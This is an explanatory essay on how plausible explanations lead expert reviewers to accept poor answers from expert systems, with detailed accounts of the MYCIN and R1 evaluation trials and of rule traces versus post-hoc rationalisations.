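# Why plausible explanations lead expert reviewers to accept poor answers from expert systems

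## What does it mean for experts to judge an expert system?

An expert system, sometimes called a knowledge-based system, is a computer program that answers questions in a specialist field by applying knowledge that human experts have supplied, usually as if-then rules. Researchers developed the approach in the 1960s and 1970s, and by the 1980s companies were using it to configure computers, interpret measurements from oil wells and advise on corporate tax. In *Expert Systems*, Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) take "expert" to imply competence and narrow specialisation, and they attribute much of the programs' success to their narrowness.

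Before anyone relies on an expert system, someone has to find out whether its answers are good. Often the only practical method is to ask specialists, here called reviewers, whether the answers are acceptable. But when the system also gives a reason for its answer, a reviewer may accept a poor answer because the reason sounds right. The same can happen with today's AI language models, since their answers often come with fluent explanations and specialists often judge them.

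### How a rule-based system reaches its advice

MYCIN, which a group at Stanford University built in the 1970s, helped physicians identify the bacteria behind serious infections and choose antibiotics. Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, print one of its rules, Rule 009, which amounts to this:

> IF the organism is Gram-negative and the organism is a coccus, THEN conclude (0.8) that it is Neisseria.

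The Gram stain is a dye test that sorts bacteria into two broad groups, a coccus is a round bacterium, and Neisseria is the genus that includes one of the main causes of meningitis. The 0.8 is a certainty factor, which *Details of the Consultation System* defines as a number from -1 to +1 that modifies the strength of a rule's inference. Here it is how strongly to believe in Neisseria if both conditions definitely hold. If the conditions are doubtful, MYCIN scales the figure down. The number doesn't need to be as exact as it looks. *The Problem of Evaluation*, a chapter by MYCIN's developers looking back on their trials, reports that the program's decisions changed very little over a wide range of scales for the factors.

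One rule rarely settles a case, so the program chains rules together. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* gives the basic pattern, in which a program that has A can conclude C if A leads to B and B leads to C. MYCIN mostly ran its chains backwards, from the goal to the evidence. In an example from Scott and colleagues, the goal is to identify an organism from a blood culture. Rule 009 does not fit because the organism is a rod. Rule 003 could supply the identity, but only once MYCIN has the organism's category, the family of bacteria it belongs to. Finding the category becomes a new goal, and MYCIN tries Rule 037. Under that rule, the organism is probably one of the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of mostly gut bacteria, if it is Gram-negative, is a rod, can grow with or without oxygen, and was not acquired in hospital (0.8). MYCIN already has the first three facts, but no rule yields the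 fourth, so it asks the physician whether the patient acquired the infection in hospital. When it has a list of likely organisms, it selects drugs to cover them.

The physician can type WHY instead of answering. This calls up the explanation facility, the part of an expert system that reports why it asked a question or how it reached a conclusion. MYCIN prints that the information will help determine the organism's category, then lists the three conditions of Rule 037 that already hold, the condition not yet established, the conclusion with its certainty factor, and the rule's number. A second WHY moves one step up the chain of rules, to Rule 003 and the organism's identity, while HOW moves down the chain towards the evidence. If the physician asks how MYCIN established that the organism grows with or without oxygen, it cites Rule 027, which gave that conclusion a certainty factor of 0.8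 and gave 0.2 to the alternative that the organism is anaerobic. If asked the same about the Gram stain, MYCIN prints "You said so" and the number of the question.

Such a printout is a rule trace, an explanation that lists the rules the system applied. The explanation facility assembles it from a running record of each goal in the consultation, the rules MYCIN tried for that goal, and whether they succeeded. Scott and colleagues say they did the work partly because they expected experts to be more likely to accept a program that could explain its actions.

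A rule trace doesn't show why the rules hold. MYCIN could not have explained this because, as Bobrow and colleagues point out, it only associated diseases with symptoms and treatments, and had no model of how diseases cause symptoms or how treatments cure them. A physician who reads Rule 037 has to fill in the bacteriology from memory, and a well-trained one probably does so without noticing. The trace may therefore be convincing partly because of knowledge the physician supplies.

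### Why the marks come from expert opinion

Some programs are easy to judge. In *Expert system verification and validation*, O'Keefe and O'Leary (1993) give the example of a compiler, which translates programming languages into machine instructions and is invalid if it mistranslates any legal code. They contrast this with a page of written tax advice. Even comparing that page with another adviser's plan takes considerable expertise, and the difference may still be hard to measure.

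To score a system at all, an evaluator needs a reference standard (often called a gold standard), the answer or judgement that counts as correct. *The Problem of Evaluation* distinguishes two candidates:

- what eventually turns out to be the correct answer;
- what a human expert says is correct, given the same information as the program.

Checking an expert system's answers against the facts sounds better than checking them against expert opinion, and sometimes it is possible. Researchers can check a new blood test for liver disease against biopsies from the same patients. This approach worked badly for MYCIN. Suppose the program recommends drugs that cover four likely bacteria, and the laboratory later grows a fifth, a rare one that none of the specialists on the case expected. It is hard to say in what sense the advice was wrong. The patient's outcome is also unreliable evidence, since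 some patients die despite the best available treatment and others recover despite the wrong antibiotic. In some fields, the decision itself affects the outcome. O'Keefe and O'Leary describe a bank that withdraws its support from a company because its expert predicts the company will do badly. If the company is in trouble a year later, the prediction may have helped cause it.

MYCIN's developers therefore chose the second standard. They counted the program as correct if it agreed with the experts, even if both turned out to be wrong. This is a reasonable standard for an adviser, who can only work with the information at hand. But it makes the score only as good as the experts' judgement, and experts miss things. Either O'Keefe or O'Leary helped to validate a system for selecting personnel, and found that in several test cases the earlier human expert had overlooked or misread something and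 the system had the better answer.

Experts also disagree with one another. In the last of the MYCIN trials, according to *The Problem of Evaluation*, a randomly chosen pair of specialists could be expected to differ about four times in ten on whether a recommended treatment was acceptable. The trial's rating scale allowed for differences of opinion by letting reviewers mark a treatment as equivalent to their own choice, as an acceptable alternative, or as not acceptable. A field with several good treatments needs the middle grade, but each reviewer decides which alternatives count as acceptable. Something other than the answer could most easily influence the verdict when a reviewer is making that decision.

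### What the reviewer is judging

If a reviewer reads a prescription and the reason for it, and has to say whether "this" is acceptable, "this" could mean the prescription, the reason, or the two together.

Evaluators have good reason to ask reviewers what they think of a system's argument. Chandrasekaran (1983), in *On Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Systems for Medical Diagnosis*, argues that evaluators should examine a program's intermediate conclusions as well as its final answer, partly because the structure of its reasoning helps to show how well it will handle larger domains. But when the review form allows only one verdict, a reviewer who finds the argument sound, and has not worked out the treatment independently, ticks "acceptable". The evaluator counts that tick as approval of the treatment.

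In a hypothetical case, a 70-year-old woman has a fever, a stiff neck and increasing confusion. She has no allergies. The laboratory finds Gram-positive rods in her spinal fluid, which points to Listeria, a bacterium that causes meningitis mainly in older people, newborns and people with weakened immunity. An expert system recommends the antibiotic ceftriaxone alone. This is a serious mistake because ceftriaxone does not work against Listeria. The patient needs ampicillin.

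One reviewer sees only the case notes and the answer "ceftriaxone alone", so she has to ask herself what she would prescribe. To decide, she goes back to the laboratory report, easily notices the rods, and rejects the answer.

A second reviewer sees the same notes and the same prescription, followed by a reason:

> Ceftriaxone reaches high concentrations in the spinal fluid. It is active against most strains of pneumococcus and meningococcus, the two most common causes of bacterial meningitis in adults.

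Every statement in the reason is true. He recognises each one, perhaps from his own teaching, and agrees. With the reason in front of him, he only has to check two familiar facts, which is easier than his colleague's task and doesn't require him to ask what the rods mean. He marks the prescription acceptable. He judged everything in the reason correctly, but it omits the fact that makes the prescription unacceptable.

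The example shows only that the mechanism is possible, and a reason can also help a reviewer judge correctly. If the system had recommended ampicillin and cited the Gram-positive rods, a reviewer who had skimmed the laboratory report might have reread it and rightly accepted an answer that at first seemed odd. This would not show that the system had used the rods to reach its answer. A general rise in acceptance is therefore ambiguous. *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice* (Ye and Johnson, 1995) found that explanations can make a system's advice more acceptable to practising auditors, but that finding alone does not show whether the additional advice they accepted was good or bad.

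### Counting acceptances

To tell the two apart, an evaluator has to count verdicts on right answers separately from verdicts on wrong ones. In an invented example, a system answers ten cases, and by a trustworthy reference standard six answers are right and four are wrong. Comparable reviewers judge the answers, once without reasons and once with them.

| | Right answers accepted (of 6) | Wrong answers accepted (of 4) | All answers accepted (of 10) |
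|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Answer with reason | 6 | 3 | 9 |

The acceptance rate, which is the share of all answers that reviewers accept, rises from 60% to 90%. The false acceptance rate, which is the share of wrong answers that reviewers accept, rises from 25% (1 of 4) to 75% (3 of 4). The ten answers are the same in both rows, so the system has not improved, but a report that gave only the acceptance rate would make the version with reasons look much better.

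The false acceptance rate is easy to confuse with the share of accepted answers that are wrong, which in the second row is 3 of 9, or 33%. Both that share and the overall acceptance rate depend heavily on how many wrong answers the test contains. O'Keefe and O'Leary describe a similar problem in systems that predict bankruptcy. Only about 2 to 5% of American firms fail in a given year, so a system could classify 95% of firms correctly without identifying any that failed. Similarly, if 95 of a system's 100 answers are right, a reviewer who approves everything will accept only five wrong answers, but the false acceptance rate will be 100%.

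These terms allow an exact statement of the bias. Take a wrong answer to a given case, and show it to comparable reviewers either alone or with a plausible reason, meaning one that a reader finds convincing. The bias is present if, over many such answers,

P(accept, given a wrong answer with a reason) > P(accept, given the same wrong answer alone).

In the table, the difference is 75% minus 25%, or 50 percentage points. Under the definition, the reason can be true, as it was in the meningitis case, and the reviewer can be careful and qualified.

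It does require someone to establish which answers are wrong without relying on the verdicts under test. The second reference standard, expert opinion, can fail this requirement. If "correct" means that the reviewer accepted the answer, no accepted answer can be wrong, and the false acceptance rate is zero by definition. A majority vote does not help much if every panel member has read the same persuasive reason before voting. Expert opinion can still serve as the standard, but only if the experts formed it without seeing the system's reason.

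## What happened when experts reviewed MYCIN and R1?

By 1973, MYCIN's developers had run about a hundred cases of bacteraemia, an infection of the blood, through the program, and its advice increasingly impressed their own colleagues. Praise from insiders is weak evidence, and other AI projects had drawn criticism for relying on it, so the group had independent reviewers evaluate the program three times in the 1970s. Few expert systems of the period were formally reviewed, but R1, which planned the layout of computers for a manufacturer, was also among them.

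### Two trials in which reviewers knew they were judging a computer

*The Problem of Evaluation* describes all three MYCIN trials. Edward Shortliffe ran the first for his 1974 dissertation, using 15 cases and five reviewers, who were infectious-disease faculty and fellows at Stanford. Each reviewer ran the first case through MYCIN to get a feel for the program, then read printouts of MYCIN's questions and advice for the other 14. At several points, Shortliffe had inserted questions for the reviewers about whether the patient needed treatment, which of the organisms found were significant, what those organisms were, whether the drugs would cover them, and how good the consultation was overall.

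A majority of the reviewers approved of MYCIN's performance in just under 75% of cases. The developers had wanted 90% before letting anyone use it on patients, but they didn't know what a human specialist would have scored.

Of the three trials, this one gave reviewers the best view of how MYCIN worked, because its questions showed a good deal about what information it used. But every reviewer saw the same kind of printout, so the trial can't show whether the questions made the advice more convincing. They may have made it less convincing, since the reviewers complained that they couldn't get a feel for the patients from a list of MYCIN's questions and wondered how the program could.

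For the second trial, in the mid-1970s, the group recruited five reviewers from Stanford and five from other centres, because critics had pointed out that prescribing habits and bacterial resistance to drugs vary by region. The reviewers read copies of 15 patients' charts, up to the point where someone had to choose a treatment, and filled in forms about MYCIN's advice instead of running the program themselves this time. They were paid a small amount, but some still kept the forms for more than a year.

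The developers had improved MYCIN's rules considerably since the first trial, but approval was again about 75%. That is the share of cases in which a majority of reviewers approved, and half the reviewers were from outside Stanford. The published report of the second trial also gives a figure of 90.9% for advice that met the standards of Stanford's experts alone. This can't be a share of the 15 cases, since 13 out of 15 is 86.7% and 14 out of 15 is 93.3%. The 90.9% is easier to achieve because it compares MYCIN with specialists at the institution that developed it, so the program gets credit for sharing their habits.

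In both trials the reviewers knew that the advice came from a computer, and the developers came to suspect that the reviewers judged it more harshly than they would have judged a colleague's. One reviewer in the second trial, who had not seen the patient, doubted that the computer had "an adequate sense of how sick this patient is" and added that one would have to see such a patient to judge.

### The trial that hid the computer

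In the third trial, described in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979), the group mixed MYCIN's advice with advice from people. A physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods chose ten past cases of meningitis from a county hospital. All were difficult to diagnose, and they included tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial infections. MYCIN and eight people each received a summary of every case and prescribed a treatment. The people were five members of Stanford's infectious-disease faculty, a postdoctoral fellow, a resident (a doctor in specialist training) and a medical student. Together with the treatment the hospital had actually given, this made ten prescriptions per case.

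Eight specialists from other institutions, who had all published on managing meningitis, reviewed the prescriptions. They did not know who had written each one, or that one of the prescribers was a program. For each case, they were to write down their own treatment first, then grade each of the ten prescriptions as equivalent, an acceptable alternative or not acceptable. This produced 800 verdicts on 100 prescriptions. In the scores below, "acceptable" covers the first two grades.

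| Prescriber | Favourable verdicts (of 80) | Cases in which most reviewers approved (of 10) | Cases in which the treatment missed a treatable infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty member 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty member 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty member 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
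| Faculty member 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty member 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN scored highest, at 65%. The best human scored 62.5%, and the five faculty members averaged 55.5%. MYCIN's lead over the best human was only two verdicts out of 80. Even if all 80 verdicts were independent, the margin of error on MYCIN's score would be about ten percentage points either way, and the scores of four of the five faculty members fall within it. Yu and colleagues did find a statistically significant difference among the prescribers (p < 0.01), but that test compared all of them, from MYCIN down to the student, who scored 30%. The trial supports their conclusion that MYCIN compared favourably with the specialists, but it doesn't establish that MYCIN was better than the best of them.

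MYCIN's treatment failed to win majority approval in three of the ten cases, and in all three it had prescribed penicillin. In one, a case of meningococcal meningitis, four reviewers would have prescribed penicillin too. The other four wanted to add chloramphenicol until the laboratory had identified the organism, and they marked penicillin alone as not acceptable. In the other two cases, one of them a Listeria infection, most reviewers preferred two drugs. Yet MYCIN's treatment covered every treatable infection in all ten cases.

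The reviewers' ratings of the human prescribers also didn't match the laboratory's findings. The best-rated faculty member missed a treatable infection once, while the worst-rated missed none. This doesn't prove the reviewers were wrong, because a doctor can cover the right organism by prescribing far too much. The county hospital's doctors missed no treatable infections, but they gave two or three drugs in eight cases, six of which needed only one drug or none.

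### How little the reviewers agreed

The human scores changed how the developers saw their earlier results. Because Stanford's specialists could not reach 90%, it made little sense to demand that of a program. Chandrasekaran called it the "superhuman human" fallacy when an evaluator holds a machine to a standard that no person meets.

But the low human scores also raised doubts about the reviewers. In 1979 Reed Letsinger, a graduate student in the group, reanalysed the 800 verdicts, and *The Problem of Evaluation* gives his results. On average, two reviewers agreed about a treatment 59.1% of the time. Across all ten prescribers, 428 of the 800 verdicts (53.5%) were favourable. Two reviewers who gave favourable verdicts at random at that rate would agree about 50% of the time, so the specialists agreed only about nine percentage points more often than they would have by chance.

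Letsinger also found no two-thirds majority, meaning at least six of the eight reviewers, on 53 of the 100 prescriptions. The disagreement was spread fairly evenly across cases and prescribers, so a few odd ones had not caused most of it. Differences in leniency didn't explain it either, because pairs of reviewers with similar approval rates agreed hardly any more often than pairs with different ones. There were slight signs of rival schools of thought, but they were too weak to account for much. The reviewers did agree more about one another's treatments. When a reviewer's own choice matched one of the ten prescriptions, the other seven approved it 69.9% of the time on average. Much of the disagreement was therefore about treatments that none of the reviewers would have chosen but that some were willing to accept.

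Verdicts on such treatments are the ones that a reason could most easily sway, and the trial shows that they were common.

Letsinger found 37 plainly inconsistent verdicts, 4.6% of the total. In 15 of them, a reviewer rejected a treatment identical to the one he had just recommended. In the other 22, a reviewer gave different marks to identical treatments for the same patient. The likely cause is that the prescriptions listed doses as well as drugs. The developers had told reviewers to judge acceptability on the choice of drugs alone, and asked about doses separately, but some reviewers apparently marked treatments down for their doses anyway. If so, these specialists let information they had been told to ignore affect their verdicts because it was printed next to the answer. Reviewers might find an explanation just as hard to set aside, even though it isn't part of the treatment as a dose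 is.

The reviewers' own answers may not have been independent of the prescriptions either. The form asked them to write down a treatment before turning to the list of ten prescriptions, but nobody could stop them from looking at the list first. When Letsinger compared the two groups, the reviewers scored higher than Stanford's faculty, and the developers suspected that the list had reminded them of treatments. A panel's recommendations are therefore a doubtful reference standard unless the reviewers write them before seeing the list.

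### Which way the bias ran

MYCIN's developers recorded a bias against the computer in the first two trials. They based this on the reviewers' comments and never measured the size of the bias. To measure it, they would have had to show the same advice to comparable reviewers, telling some that it came from a computer and others that it came from a doctor.

Comparing the trials doesn't show whether distrust of computers lowered MYCIN's score. A majority of reviewers approved of MYCIN's advice in about 75% of cases in the first two trials, when they knew a computer was involved, and in 70% in the third, when they didn't. If distrust had lowered the earlier scores, one would expect a higher score in the third trial. But that trial dealt with a different disease and deliberately used hard cases, so the drop doesn't rule out distrust.

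Reviewers in the meningitis trial saw only the drugs and doses prescribed, in a uniform format and random order, so the trial did not test how explanations affect reviewers' judgments. Yu and colleagues list MYCIN's ability to justify its recommendations among the capabilities that might help a practising physician, but it played no part in the scores. Including explanations would have been hard, because reviewers could have identified the machine at once from a rule trace, with its numbered rules and certainty factors. The uniform format protected MYCIN from prejudice against computers, but it also removed anything that might have prejudiced reviewers in its favour.

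Both prejudices can affect the same trial and cancel out in the approval rate. If a reviewer rejects one good answer because it comes from a computer and accepts one bad answer because its explanation sounds right, the approval rate is the same as if the reviewer had judged both correctly.

The two mistakes also do different kinds of harm. O'Keefe and O'Leary (1993), in *Performing and Managing Expert System Validation*, call the probability of rejecting a valid system the builder's risk, because the builder has to keep working on a system that was already good enough. They call the probability of accepting an invalid system the user's risk. Distrust of computers adds to the builder's risk, and MYCIN's developers, who were builders, took care to remove that distrust. Undue trust in an explanation adds to the user's risk. O'Keefe and O'Leary argue that the user's risk must be close to zero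 for medical systems, but that R1's owners could tolerate a high one because the people who had done the job before were not very good at it.

### R1's acceptance trial

Digital Equipment Corporation let its customers choose the components of their computers, so most of the systems it sold were one of a kind. For each order, someone had to check that nothing was missing and work out how to fit the parts together. John McDermott, of Carnegie Mellon University, developed R1 to do this for VAX-11/780 computers. R1 added any missing components and drew diagrams of how to arrange the 90 or so parts of a typical system. By September 1979 it had about 750 rules and a database describing 420 components.

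Digital tested R1 in October and November. Rushby (1988), in *Quality Measures and Assurance for AI Software*, describes the test, drawing on a 1983 account by Gaschnig and others. The plan was for 12 experts to examine R1's work on 50 orders. The developers would then correct the faults and repeat the test every three weeks with 50 new orders, until the program was accurate enough. In practice, each round used only the 10 most recent orders. After five rounds, Digital judged R1 good enough for routine use.

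In *The Formative Years*, his own account from 1981, McDermott also describes 50 recent orders reviewed in groups of 10, but he says there were six experts. Perhaps only half of the planned panel took part, though neither account says so. The experts spent eight hours on the first order, two on the second and about an hour on each of the others. They found 12 mistakes, 10 of which concerned details finer than human configurers normally worked out. McDermott says the experts were extremely impressed and thought R1 would probably do the job better than people, whose attention lapses. He mentions no test in which people configured the same orders, so this was the experts' opinion, not a measured comparison like the one in the meningitis trial.

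After the trial, people at Digital expected that R1 would soon configure at least 90% of orders correctly. A year later, according to Rushby, a human expert was reviewing R1's configurations and changing 40% to 50% of them. Nobody knew whether the technicians who assembled the computers were following R1's detailed layouts at all.

It is tempting to conclude that the experts had passed a bad program. McDermott's figures suggest something less dramatic. Between May and December 1980, staff at Digital's plants filed problem reports on about 40% of orders. An engineer traced the problems to five causes, which were about equally common:

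- a wrong description of a component in the database;
- a wrong rule;
- a missing rule;
- a mistake in the data that someone had fed into R1;
- confusion on the part of the person reporting, when R1 had made no mistake.

Only the first three were faults in R1 or its database. They accounted for three fifths of the 40%, or 24% of orders. In the trial, the experts had found 12 mistakes in 50 orders, which is also 24% if no order had more than one. The match is partly luck, since the developers corrected R1 during the trial, rewrote it in early 1980, and by June were giving it more complex orders. Still, the experts' count of mistakes would have been a better guide to R1's performance the following year than their enthusiasm was.

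Some of the human changes may not have been corrections. About 20% of orders were incomplete, and R1 added the missing parts, as its designers had intended. But the plants assembled what they could and asked the customer about the rest, so R1's plan for the completed system was of no use to them. The trial's experts had judged whether the configurations were correct, not whether the plants could use them.

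Rushby's main criticism is that the trial was too easy. Many of the orders were trivial, and nobody had looked for difficult ones on which R1 might fail. The experts also disagreed about the right way to configure a system, and Digital had not settled on a reference standard beforehand. McDermott later described R1 at the end of the trial as "a very inexperienced configurer", because it had been given only a tiny fraction of the possible orders.

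Like the meningitis reviewers, the experts who reviewed R1 judged its output. Neither account mentions any reasons given to them with the diagrams. If they were too optimistic about R1, the cause was more likely an easy sample than a persuasive explanation. Undue confidence in a system therefore does not by itself show that its reasons misled anyone.

### Who first said that reasons make experts accept doubtful answers?

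The 1983 account by Gaschnig and others, which Rushby used for R1's history, also gave advice on evaluating expert systems, drawing on the MYCIN trials. It would be a natural place to find the claim that plausible explanations lead reviewers to accept poor answers. Rushby and *The Problem of Evaluation* both report its warning that reviewers may be biased by their opinions of computers, and its recommendation to conceal which answers came from the program. Neither reports a similar warning about the reasons a program gives for its answers.

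*The Problem of Evaluation* treats explanations as something that helps a system win acceptance. MYCIN's developers group them with the wording of questions and help for confused users, and think these features may matter as much to a system's success as the quality of its advice. They recommend testing the quality of the advice first and its acceptability to users afterwards, so that if users reject a system whose advice has proved good, its developers will know to look for the fault in how it communicates. They don't discuss the opposite outcome, in which users accept advice they should have rejected.

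The same chapter describes an experiment that could have tested the claim. The developers suggest comparing two versions of a system that differ in only one interactive feature, to find out which features it needs to be accepted. If that feature had been explanations, and right and wrong answers had been counted separately, the experiment would have measured how explanations affected how often reviewers accepted wrong answers. The developers' example is their test of MYCIN's certainty factors, which examined the program's decisions rather than its reviewers.

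Rushby came closer in 1988, when he observed that the explanation facilities of the day served more to justify a system's decisions than to alert users to weaknesses in them. He took an example from Bell. If a system reports that it used facts A and B but not C, a user who thinks C is important will be cautious about the advice. An explanation that mentions only A and B gives no such warning. The reason in the hypothetical meningitis case could mislead in the same way, because it left out the Gram-positive rods. But Rushby offers no data on whether explanations did mislead people, and elsewhere in the same work he recommends them as an aid to testing. He suggests that testers could get through many cases with little effort by looking only for implausible results, and that the explanation facility might help them decide what is plausible. This method would miss a wrong answer with a convincing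 reason.

O'Keefe and O'Leary warned more directly in 1993 that a poorly validated system with a beautifully designed interface may be dangerous, because its superficial quality can induce "unwarranted credibility". But their example is about speed and presentation, and they give no evidence for it. They also say that there was then no way to measure credibility, meaning how far users believe in a system.

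None of these works states outright that experts accept doubtful answers when they come with an explanation, and no earlier source for the claim has been found. The closest statements are based on argument and experience. As late as 1995, Ye and Johnson wrote that there was little empirical evidence that explanation facilities influenced whether users accepted advice, right or wrong.

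## Is the reason a system gives the cause of its answer?

A reviewer who reads a reason beside an answer will usually take it as an account of how the system reached that answer, and sometimes it is. A reason is faithful if it reports what actually produced the answer. Faithfulness is separate from both plausibility and truth. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that an explanation can be fluent and persuasive without capturing the computations that influenced the output. In the hypothetical meningitis case, every statement in the reason for prescribing ceftriaxone was true, but the wording could not show whether those facts had led the system to that answer.

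### Four reasons for one conclusion

MYCIN had a rule against giving tetracycline, an antibiotic, to patients under eight. Clancey (1982), in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, uses this rule to show how much a rule leaves out. Suppose a system applies it to a seven-year-old with a streptococcal throat infection. The system could support its decision in four ways, shown here with invented wordings.

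| Kind of reason | What the reviewer reads | How the system produces it |
|---|---|---|
| Rule trace | "The patient is 7. If the patient is under 8, do not prescribe tetracycline." | It prints the rule it applied. |
| Canned text | "Tetracycline is not recommended for young children." | It prints a sentence that a programmer wrote in advance for this conclusion. |
| Justification from domain principles | "Tetracycline collects in growing bones and teeth and permanently discolours the teeth." | It consults the medical knowledge that justifies the rule. |
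| Reconstructed account | "Many streptococci resist tetracycline, so it might not cure this infection." | Once it has the answer, it searches separate medical knowledge for a path from the facts of the case to that answer. |

All four are reasonable things to tell a doctor, but they relate to the decision differently. The rule trace records the step the system took. The canned text matches that step only if someone keeps it up to date. If the developers raised the age limit to 12 and forgot to update the sentence, the system would keep printing the old one, and a reviewer would notice nothing wrong. *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility* (Moore and Paris, 1991) rejects canned text for this reason.

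The justification from domain principles explains why the rule is good. MYCIN could not have produced it, because the rule contains nothing about bones or teeth. Such a justification is faithful only if the system, or a program that wrote its rules, used those principles.

The reconstructed account is a post-hoc explanation, meaning one the system composes after it has the answer. In this example it is also a rationalisation, because it makes the answer look justified without reporting what produced it. The system has no rule about resistance. A reviewer could discover this by changing the patient's age to 30 and keeping the infection the same. The system would no longer rule out tetracycline, although the bacteria would be just as resistant.

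Some researchers deliberately designed systems to reconstruct an explanation. *A review of explanation methods for heuristic expert systems* (Lacave and Díez, 2004) describes the work of Wick and colleagues, who argued that people explaining a solution don't recite every step they took, and sometimes add arguments that played no part in finding it. Their prototype, REX, took clues from an expert system's reasoning and built a separate explanation from them. This may suit a user who wants to understand why an answer makes sense, but it is less suited to a reviewer looking for errors, because the search for support starts from the answer, whether right or wrong. A successful search shows only that some argument for the answer exists, though a failed one might be a useful warning.

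### How an accurate rule trace can mislead

Clancey found the limits of rule traces when he tried to teach with them. He and his colleagues had built GUIDON, a program that used MYCIN's rules to tutor medical students. They expected MYCIN's explanation facility to do much of the tutoring, and Clancey was surprised by how little it could help students.

Rule 535 shows the problem. In simplified form, it reads:

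> IF the infection is meningitis, and there is only circumstantial evidence about the organism, and the meningitis is bacterial, and the patient is over 17, and the patient is an alcoholic, THEN the cause may be pneumococcus (0.3) or E. coli (0.2).

Of the rule's five conditions, only the alcoholism is evidence for pneumococcus in the ordinary sense. The rule's author included the age condition so that MYCIN would not ask whether a child was an alcoholic. The first three conditions mainly control the order of work, so that MYCIN establishes that the patient has meningitis, and that it is bacterial, before it considers particular bacteria. The trace is accurate in every line, but it prints all five conditions in the same form, so a reader could easily conclude that being over 17 is also evidence for pneumococcus.

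The trace also omits the medical argument, which is that alcoholics are more likely to inhale secretions that carry bacteria from the mouth and throat into the lungs, and that their defences against infection are weaker. Clancey wrote a program that added such explanations to MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis. An explanation usually covered only one step in the course of an infection, so the reader had to supply the others.

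The order of MYCIN's questions can also mislead. In one consultation that Clancey prints, MYCIN asks in turn about neurosurgery, crowded living conditions, alcohol, and whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. A physician who asked these questions would probably be following up a series of suspicions, but MYCIN was trying its rules in numerical order. Its broader plan of moving from general diagnoses to specific ones did resemble a physician's, but the explanation facility could not report that plan because the rule authors had built it into the order of the rules' conditions.

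Clancey concluded that rules like MYCIN's leave out three kinds of knowledge, which he called support, structure and strategy. Rule 543, for example, links steroid treatment to three possible causes of meningitis: E. coli (0.4), Klebsiella (0.2) and Pseudomonas (0.1). The support for this rule is that steroids weaken the immune system, so bacteria that normally live in the body can cause an infection. The structure classifies these bacteria as unusual causes of meningitis. The strategy is to widen the search to unusual causes when a patient's immune system is weak.

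Clancey thinks an explanation satisfies people when it connects with something they already accept. Most people are content to hear that tetracycline harms children by discolouring their teeth, though the explanation could continue down to chemical bonding. Satisfaction is therefore a poor test of whether an explanation is true. Teachers long told medical students that bacteria eat glucose, to help them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid suggests bacterial meningitis. Biologists have since discredited that explanation, but the rule still works.

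### Explaining from the knowledge that produced the answer

William Swartout responded by making the program's rules and its explanations come from the same source. Lacave and Díez describe his 1983 system, XPLAIN, which he developed to improve the explanations of a program that advised on digitalis, a heart drug. XPLAIN held medical facts about cause and effect, and general principles for using them. An automatic programmer refined an abstract goal step by step into the operations of the advisory program, and XPLAIN recorded each step. To explain a piece of advice, it translated the relevant part of that record into English.

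In the tetracycline example, such a system would hold the principle of avoiding drugs with undesirable effects and the fact that tetracycline discolours growing teeth, and would derive the age rule from them. If a developer corrected the fact, the rule and its explanation would change together, which is impossible with canned text.

Swartout and his colleagues developed the idea into a framework called the Explainable Expert System. Moore and Paris, who worked on it, list fidelity as a requirement, meaning that the explanation facility must compose its text directly from the knowledge the system uses to solve problems. One of their examples comes from a program that advises programmers on coding style. It recommends replacing the Lisp command SETQ with SETF because SETF can assign values to more kinds of variable. The knowledge base contains many differences between the two commands. The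 system gives this one because it is relevant to making code easier to maintain, which is also the reason for the recommendation.

But the system composed that explanation to meet a goal that Moore and Paris label persuading the user, and mentioning a drawback of SETF would not have served that goal. An explanation can draw every sentence from the right knowledge and still leave out any reasons against the advice.

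Fidelity also does not guarantee a right answer. If the shared knowledge contains a false principle, the answer and its explanation will agree with each other, and both will be wrong. A false fact about the patient has the same effect. Clancey prints a consultation in which MYCIN asks whether a patient called J. Smith is a "compromised host", meaning someone with weakened defences against infection. The user types NO. MYCIN concludes with complete certainty that Smith is not immunosuppressed, and from that, again with complete certainty, that he has not received steroids. It therefore sets Rule 543 aside without asking about steroids. If the user had forgotten that Smith was taking steroid tablets, MYCIN would have discarded real evidence about the cause of the meningitis, and its trace would have reported each step faithfully. A reviewer could have used the trace to find the mistake, but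 only if they thought to ask about steroids.

Few developers took up Swartout's approach. In *A New Approach to Expert System Explanations* (1998), Barzilay, McCullough and colleagues reported that developers were reluctant to write out the abstract knowledge it needed, which seemed to contribute nothing to the system's main job. They also thought reconstruction was wasteful, because the explainer had to repeat much of the reasoning. In their own system, which recommended computer security measures, the reasoning program filled in a second, simpler model as it worked, and the system drew its explanations from that model. When the reasoning program recorded that a defence prevented some kind of damage, it also recorded where this held and what would cancel the defence. The simpler model left out both details and linked only the defence and the damage.

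### Do experts know what produced their own judgements?

A rule trace can accurately show how a program reached its answer without showing how the experts who supplied the rules reason. When Clancey's group asked physicians to justify rules that they believed and followed, the physicians very often could not say why the rules were correct, or gave reasons so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not reporting steps they had consciously taken. Clancey didn't think this made the rules unsound. The steps between evidence and conclusion are much the same in every case, so an experienced physician doesn't need to go through them each time.

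He also noticed that physicians used causal arguments to confirm a diagnosis they had already made. A physician who has diagnosed pneumonia and a blood infection might add that the bacteria obviously entered the blood from the lungs. This is a useful check, because a diagnosis with no plausible causal explanation should be reconsidered. But it is a post-hoc explanation, and a knowledge engineer would be mistaken to treat it as the reasoning that led to the diagnosis.

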